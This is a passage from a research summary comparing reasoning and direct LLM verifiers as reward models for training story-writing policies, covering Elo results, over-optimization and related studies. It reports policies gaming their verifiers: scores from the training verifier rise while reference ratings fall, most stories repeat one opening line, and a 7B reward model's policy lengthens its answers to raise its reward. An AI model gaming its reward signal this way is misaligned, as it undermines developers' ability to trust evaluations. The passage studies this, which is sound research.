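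On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning verifiers were more accurate at every size. For policy training, the order usually reversed. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale also used in chess. On this scale, the expected share of wins is

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

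With a policy and verifiers of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct verifier peaked at a rating of 961, and the one trained with the reasoning verifier peaked at 803. That gap corresponds to the direct verifier's policy winning 71% of comparisons. The table shows the gap between peak ratings in all eight settings. It uses a separate set of ratings that covers every policy, in which the gap for the 4-billion-parameter pair is 135.

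| Policy size | Verifier size | Direct verifier's lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct verifiers lead in seven settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals account only for the sampling of comparisons, not for differences between training runs. Ratings can also change quickly, and one policy's rose from 414 to 542 in ten training steps. Direct verifiers also lead in seven settings when ratings are averaged over each policy's five best stages, which makes the results less sensitive to such jumps.

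Over-optimization was worse with the reasoning verifiers. From its peak to the end of training, a policy lost 130 points on average with a reasoning verifier and 60 with a direct one. In the 4-billion-parameter experiment, the reasoning verifier's own rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two evaluators' scales aren't comparable, but the directions are.)

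Training a verifier for longer can also lead to a worse policy, even when the verifier's accuracy improves. In a separate experiment, a reasoning verifier trained for 250 steps of GRPO (79.2% accuracy) produced a better policy than the same verifier trained for 300 steps (82.3% accuracy).

### How can lower accuracy give a better policy?

An accuracy score counts errors, but their effect on a policy depends on where they occur. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. Let Δ measure how much training has favoured the better answer over the worse one, relative to the frozen copy. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by

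$$\nabla \text{loss}_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \text{loss}_{\text{right}} = \beta\, \nabla \Delta$$

so each error pushes the policy in a direction that depends on the pair. Errors on unrelated pairs may largely cancel out. If the errors all favour the same feature, such as a dramatic opening line, they add up, and the policy learns to produce it. A verifier that makes fewer but more consistent errors can therefore do more damage.

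Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning verifiers may be more prone to such errors because GRPO rewards only the verdict, so the verifiers may learn reasons that work for human stories but not for the policy's. They didn't test this.

### Does the reference evaluator favour direct verifiers?

The reference evaluator is a direct verifier from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the smaller direct verifiers. For example, both might score unfamiliar stories much as the original Qwen3 models would. Policies trained with the direct verifiers would then get high ratings without writing better stories.

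In a follow-up, a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories by policies of 4 billion parameters. With 4-billion-parameter verifiers, it chose the policy trained with the direct verifier in 17 of 40 comparisons, or 43%, although the Elo gap predicts 69%. With 14-billion-parameter verifiers, it did so in 25 of 40, or 63%, compared with a predicted 82%. The total, 42 of 80, is almost even. The samples are small and the larger model used different criteria, so the follow-up doesn't refute the main result, but it gives little support for it.

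A policy could also get high ratings while writing repetitively. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verifier, 94% of the stories from the direct verifier's best policy had the same opening line. An evaluator that reads one pair at a time can't detect this repetition, though people would probably notice it at once.

The experiment also changes the training method together with the output format, so the difference may come from SFT and GRPO rather than from written reasoning. It includes no Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show how either verifier compares with a scalar reward model. The fixed test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so the reversal concerns in-distribution accuracy, and out-of-distribution accuracy might have predicted the policies' performance better.

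*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its controlled experiments, policies trained with non-reasoning verifiers scored higher and higher with their own verifier, but after a while their scores from a gold-standard verifier fell. Policies trained with reasoning verifiers got very high scores from the gold-standard verifier on both training and test prompts. The gold standard is again a language model, so a policy could earn high scores by exploiting weaknesses that the gold-standard and training verifiers share. Neither experiment can establish whether written reasoning helps until people judge the policies' answers.

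### Size and benchmark scores

Larger reward models produced better policies in two of these sources. Raychev and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter direct verifier trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better than any smaller one did. Size helped less consistently among reasoning verifiers, where the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of up to 72 billion parameters and got the best ArenaHard results with the largest. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest model. A higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy, perhaps because vulnerability to over-optimization matters more than small differences between high scores.

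Malik and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from RewardBench 2. High accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to Best-of-N results, but it is necessary but not sufficient for successful policy training, which also depends on the training setup. They advise developers to apply the top-scoring reward model's training recipe within their own workflow rather than simply download the model.
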